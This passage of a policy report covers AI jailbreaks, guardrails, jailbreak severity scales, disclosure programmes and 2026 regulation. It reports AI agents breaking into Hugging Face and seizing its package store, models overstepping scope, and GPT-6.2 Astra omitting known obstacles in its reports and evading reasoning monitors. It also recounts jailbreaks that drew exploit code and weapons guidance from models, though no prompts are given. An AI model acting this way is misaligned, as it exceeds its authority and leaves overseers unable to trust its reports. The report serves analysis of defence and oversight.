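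Interviews are limited evidence because former members may misremember or exaggerate what a chatbot contributed. They can describe the jailbreaks that worked but are less likely to remember every refusal. Interviews with twenty-seven people can show that a practice existed but not how common it was. Much of the training they described also happened before companies introduced the strictest filters of 2026, so their success is weak evidence of how those filters would perform.

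Evidence about ordinary criminals is thinner. Barton-Cooper and Gleave do not describe what the Russian cybercriminals they mention gained from jailbreaks, and the forum discussions of GLM-5.2 show only an interest in open-weight models. None of this evidence measures the share of blocked people who switch, so the 60 per cent in the illustration could be far too high or far too low.

How a guardrail blocks people may affect that share. Zhang and colleagues argue that a refusal is easy to recognise and may lead a determined user to look elsewhere, while a plausible but wrong answer could waste that user's time. This might work against an attacker, but it would also deceive every honest scientist the filter wrongly flagged, and someone might act on the wrong answer in a laboratory. Anthropic's fallback for Claude Fable 5 is more honest, and it may give blocked users less reason to go to a competitor.

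Developers' own reports draw on logs rather than people's memories, but they cover only the accounts that the developers caught. About 92 other accounts escaped notice if the 832 that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse were 90 per cent of the total, and about 7,500 did if they were 10 per cent. For the same reason, a rise in bans could mean misuse has increased or detection has improved.

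## What governments and developers do when guardrails are not enough

Governments and developers have to decide how to respond to reports of failed guardrails, even though nobody can yet measure how much harm a failure causes. In June 2026, the US government responded to one such report, about Claude Fable 5, by restricting access to the model three days after its release. The dispute that followed led companies to propose a common way of rating jailbreaks.

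### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity filters. Their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government learned of their report.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a US export control directive. Governments normally use export controls to keep sensitive technology out of foreign hands. This directive told the company to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. But Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models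 off for everyone.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says that the government's letter did not explain the national security concern in any detail, and that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. The company reviewed a report that it believed was the basis of the directive. It says the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws.

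Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models and reported that many less capable ones, including Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. All eight models it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration attack. The company concluded that the technique had unlocked only probably harmless requests, which the filters block as a safety margin. If so, an attacker would have gained nothing new from it. However, Anthropic ran this comparison itself and had a strong commercial interest in the result.

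The government relaxed the controls in stages, starting with the less restricted model, Mythos 5. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore that model, but only for a set of US organisations that the government had approved. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that their talks had made "significant progress" and that Anthropic was committed to working with the government on standards for security assessments.

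To restore access to Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99 per cent of cases. CAISI, the US government's testing body, reviewed the guardrails before the government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and the public could use the model again on 1 July. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes this as an 18-day standoff that ended with a single filter tuned to one technique. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and the new guardrails were extraordinarily strong. If the old guardrails were already that strong, the new filter probably added little security, and it gave programmers more false positives.

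### Too much or too little

Anthropic complied with the directive but objected to recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow jailbreak. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt the release of new frontier models. This is probably true, since testers have found ways around the guardrails of every well-studied model. Anthropic wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

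In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and says companies now need to consider whether to check their users' nationality.

Others think Anthropic's emphasis on narrowness is too reassuring. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite the Fable 5 case in arguing that limited jailbreaks in high-risk fields are still dangerous. A technique that finds only one kind of flaw could do great damage if the flaw is in software that every bank uses. The government may also have known something that it did not tell Anthropic, and outsiders cannot judge whether it did because its letter gave no details.

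Anthropic said testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's guardrails without finding a universal jailbreak. But the UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak that worked in single exchanges within hours, so whether the claim holds depends on how many tasks a jailbreak must work on to count as universal.

Developers and hackers disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. Shortly after the launch of Fable 5, a well-known hacker who uses the name Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" the model and published screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry and explosives. In SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic said that Pliny had only got the model past its trained refusals, and that the separate filters against the most dangerous requests still worked. It added that some of the answers did not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only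 general information from public sources. By this definition, a bypass is a jailbreak only if it gives meaningful help with serious harm. The definition is a reasonable way to set priorities, but it lets the developer decide which attacks on its own product count as jailbreaks.

### How to rate a jailbreak

In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, on which it had worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four questions and adds up the scores:

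- **Capability gain:** how far does it take an attacker beyond the tools they already have?
- **Breadth:** on how many different targets or kinds of attack does it work?
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how much effort and skill does an attacker who knows the technique need to turn it into a working attack?
- **Discoverability:** how easily can an attacker learn the technique?

The first question takes precedence. If a jailbreak adds nothing to what an attacker can already do, the assessor rates it 0, even if it is public and works every time. Otherwise the total sets a minimum rating. Assessors can raise this rating, which partly addresses the worry about narrow jailbreaks. They might do so if a narrow technique exposed a serious, unknown flaw in widely used software, or if the developer had no quick way to fix the weakness.

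In November the Frontier Model Forum, to which Anthropic belongs, released its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls the two documents strikingly similar. The Forum also asks four questions but scores each from 0 to 3:

| Factor | A score of 0 | A score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models and tools | Similar to the model with no safeguards |
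| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | A highly skilled person has to steer it | A novice can run a largely automated attack |
| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense, privileged access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

The first two scores measure severity and the last two measure likelihood. Together they give a rating from low to critical, and the capability gain limits how far the other scores can move that rating. For example, a jailbreak that makes a model flood a website with traffic until it fails scores low, because criminals can already buy that service. The jailbreak would score higher if it let the model mount a better attack than the ones on sale.

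Both schemes measure the gain against whatever is available on the day of the assessment, so the same bypass can score lower later. On Anthropic's scale, the hypothetical jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell drops from a serious rating in December 2021 to 0 today, because an attacker can now get the same answer without the model.

If Anthropic's tests of other models were accurate, Amazon's finding would also rate 0. With a shared scale, CAISI could have tested much of what was argued in June by checking whether widely available models can do the same thing, although this would not have settled the argument.

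A moving baseline makes sense for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but it would mislead anyone using the ratings to track overall danger. As unguarded models improve, more jailbreaks of the leading models will rate 0, even though criminals will be able to do more than before. A government that saw average ratings fall might conclude that guardrails had improved when dangerous capabilities had spread.

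Both schemes cover only cyberattacks, and the Forum's is unfinished. Kumari writes in *Explained* that the Forum plans to test version 1.0 against different jailbreaks and is accepting comments until 21 December 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that the Forum advises against relying on the scheme in the meantime.

### Who receives the report and who grades it

A common severity scale is of limited use if the company that made the faulty guardrail also does the scoring. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have an incentive to understate how serious a jailbreak is, because they like to announce that their models withstood outside testing. Gleave finds that developers contest even FAR.AI's severity ratings, set their own timetables for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act.

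Independent researchers have fewer options. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that by August 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report jailbreaks. To report jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a researcher had to be accepted into a programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covered even jailbreaks the company had already fixed. It was unclear whether a researcher could warn another company whose model had the same weakness.

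Other developers were harder to reach. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, by then called SpaceXAI, excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google directed users to the feedback buttons in its products, saying that such problems need long-term work by several kinds of specialist. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

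Legal caution may explain some of this silence. A developer's record of a danger could later help victims show negligence in court, so the developer may prefer not to acknowledge the report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave infer this motive from legal scholarship and have no direct evidence that it explains any particular company's behaviour.

The Fable 5 suspension led to one improvement, an Anthropic programme through which anyone can report cyber jailbreaks of the model without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers may tell other affected companies and may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. But the programme pays nothing, and it doesn't cover biological or chemical weapons, where a jailbreak could do the most harm. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the difference in treatment reflects outside pressure more than the size of the risk.

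One proposal is an independent clearinghouse that would receive jailbreak reports year-round and grade them against a standard that all the leading developers help to write. It would notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, give the companies a limited time to fix the problem, and then let the researcher publish. It would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had and how long its developer took to fix them. Such a body would have helped in June, when the government acted on a report that nobody had formally shared with Anthropic.

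The template for handling reports of flaws in AI systems is the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled reports of ordinary software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the center's existing process. The tool depends on developers choosing to take part.

Developers have a fair reason for some secrecy, because publishing a working jailbreak before it is fixed also gives it to criminals. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and would still keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential. A clearinghouse would hold working jailbreaks for every major model, making it an obvious target for thieves. It could grade reports independently, but it could not force a company to fix anything unless a law gave it that power.

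### Astra and the Critical threshold

A developer can also decide in advance that some abilities are too dangerous for its usual guardrails. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes how its members do this. A company identifies severe risks, sets a capability threshold for each, tests its models against the thresholds, and adds safeguards when a model crosses one, without waiting for anyone to misuse it.

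OpenAI's highest cybersecurity threshold is called Critical. A model reaches it if, with little or no human guidance, it can discover unknown flaws in secure systems or carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets. In August 2026, the company said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached this level. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused all work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, which included isolated test environments, limits on network access and stronger encryption of the model's files.

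Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that the Astra delay may have been the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. The delay overlapped with a separate pause in training. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company stopped some of its most advanced training for two weeks. It held back larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted the largest of these on 28 August.

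On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first Critical model, and it began the release two days later. It had used the delay to make the model refuse more cyber requests, to monitor its actions for signs that it had broken through its safeguards, and to limit its most advanced cyber abilities to trusted testers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, still said that developers must be willing to "withhold further scaling when our confidence in safety is not sufficient", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*.

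### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

In late September, OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, for a different reason. The model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports. These are faults in how the model behaves for honest users, so neither filtering malicious requests nor vetting customers would correct them. OpenAI could have released the model with sandboxes and approval prompts, but chose not to.

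Nearly two months later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. By then it required a safety review before a model could move from research to employee use and from there to public release. It had also introduced safety cases and decided to train its most advanced models without live internet access. OpenAI acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases.

The new model was not safer in every respect. According to OpenAI's safety report, which Mowshowitz quotes and criticises in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 partly because of a similar fault. However, the report compares GPT-6.2 with GPT-6, so the new model may still be better than the one OpenAI rejected.

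OpenAI also found that the model was less resistant to jailbreaks, and adjusted its refusals to compensate. In some tests, the model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning, which weakens one of the four layers OpenAI relies on. OpenAI responded partly by allowing only Daybreak Red users to access the version that refuses fewer cyber requests.

A test by the UK AI Security Institute shows how much depends on these restrictions. The institute spent five months building a simulated company network, and expected that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, at a typical cost of $168. The earlier GPT-6 Astra had also succeeded in every run it finished, so most of this ability was already on the market. The institute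 tested both models without the guardrails on the public versions.

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 shows that a developer will sometimes give up a planned release when its guardrails do not address the problem. But OpenAI wrote the thresholds, ran most of the tests and decided when the next model was good enough, so the objection to developers grading jailbreaks of their own models applies here too. It also faced strong commercial pressure, and released GPT-6.2 Astra days before its rival Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public. Outsiders saw evidence about the models OpenAI released, but had little evidence for judging the one it withheld.

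### What the law asks for

The European Union's AI Act covers both guardrails and upstream steps. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to run tests that include deliberate attacks, reduce the serious risks they find, protect the models' files and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. Its safety and security chapter calls for protections that withstand jailbreaks, with examples ranging from filtering training data to filtering requests and answers. Companies that sign the code agree not to go ahead with a model whose risks they find unacceptable. Meta declined to sign but must still comply with the act.

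Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines. It can also demand that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This is close to what Anthropic asked for in June, which was a power to stop a release through a legal procedure.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, which protections they use and how they secure their models. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state. The law covers guardrails, upstream steps and risks from models that a company uses only internally, but mainly by requiring disclosure. It sets no standard for how well a filter must work. A developer sets its own thresholds and can face a penalty if it fails to follow its published framework.

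New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach to both and comes into force on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, whereas California generally allows 15 days. OpenAI took more than two weeks to connect its agents to the attack on Hugging Face after staff found them in control of its package store, so the date the reporting period starts could matter more than its length.

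A published framework does not guarantee safety. METR (2025) wrote a template for such frameworks, based mainly on the European code and partly on SB 53, but warned that it did not believe the template reduced risks to acceptable levels.

A 2025 Illinois law bars AI systems from providing therapy in place of a licensed professional. It doesn't regulate how models are built or tested, and a chatbot company would comply mostly through guardrails and its advertising. Illinois legislators also considered SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI testified for the bill in April 2026 and retreated after public criticism, while Anthropic opposed it from the start. Limiting liability in this way would weaken one of the main incentives to build good guardrails in a country with few detailed rules about them.

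President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Fable 5 directive. Among other things, it set up a clearinghouse through which government agencies deal with software vulnerabilities. The clearinghouse helps defenders repair flaws that AI models find, but it does not govern guardrails or upstream steps. After the suspension, Anthropic promised to give the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to report significant jailbreaks quickly. These voluntary promises cover both guardrails and upstream steps.

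Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on 29 September. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes its main elements as internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. These mostly concern how a company supervises its own work before release, although an auditor could examine guardrails too. Neither the accord nor the state laws give the federal government a procedure for ordering a developer to repair a guardrail. If there is another report like Amazon's, officials may again use export controls, which can restrict who uses a model but don't set a standard for how well its filters must work.
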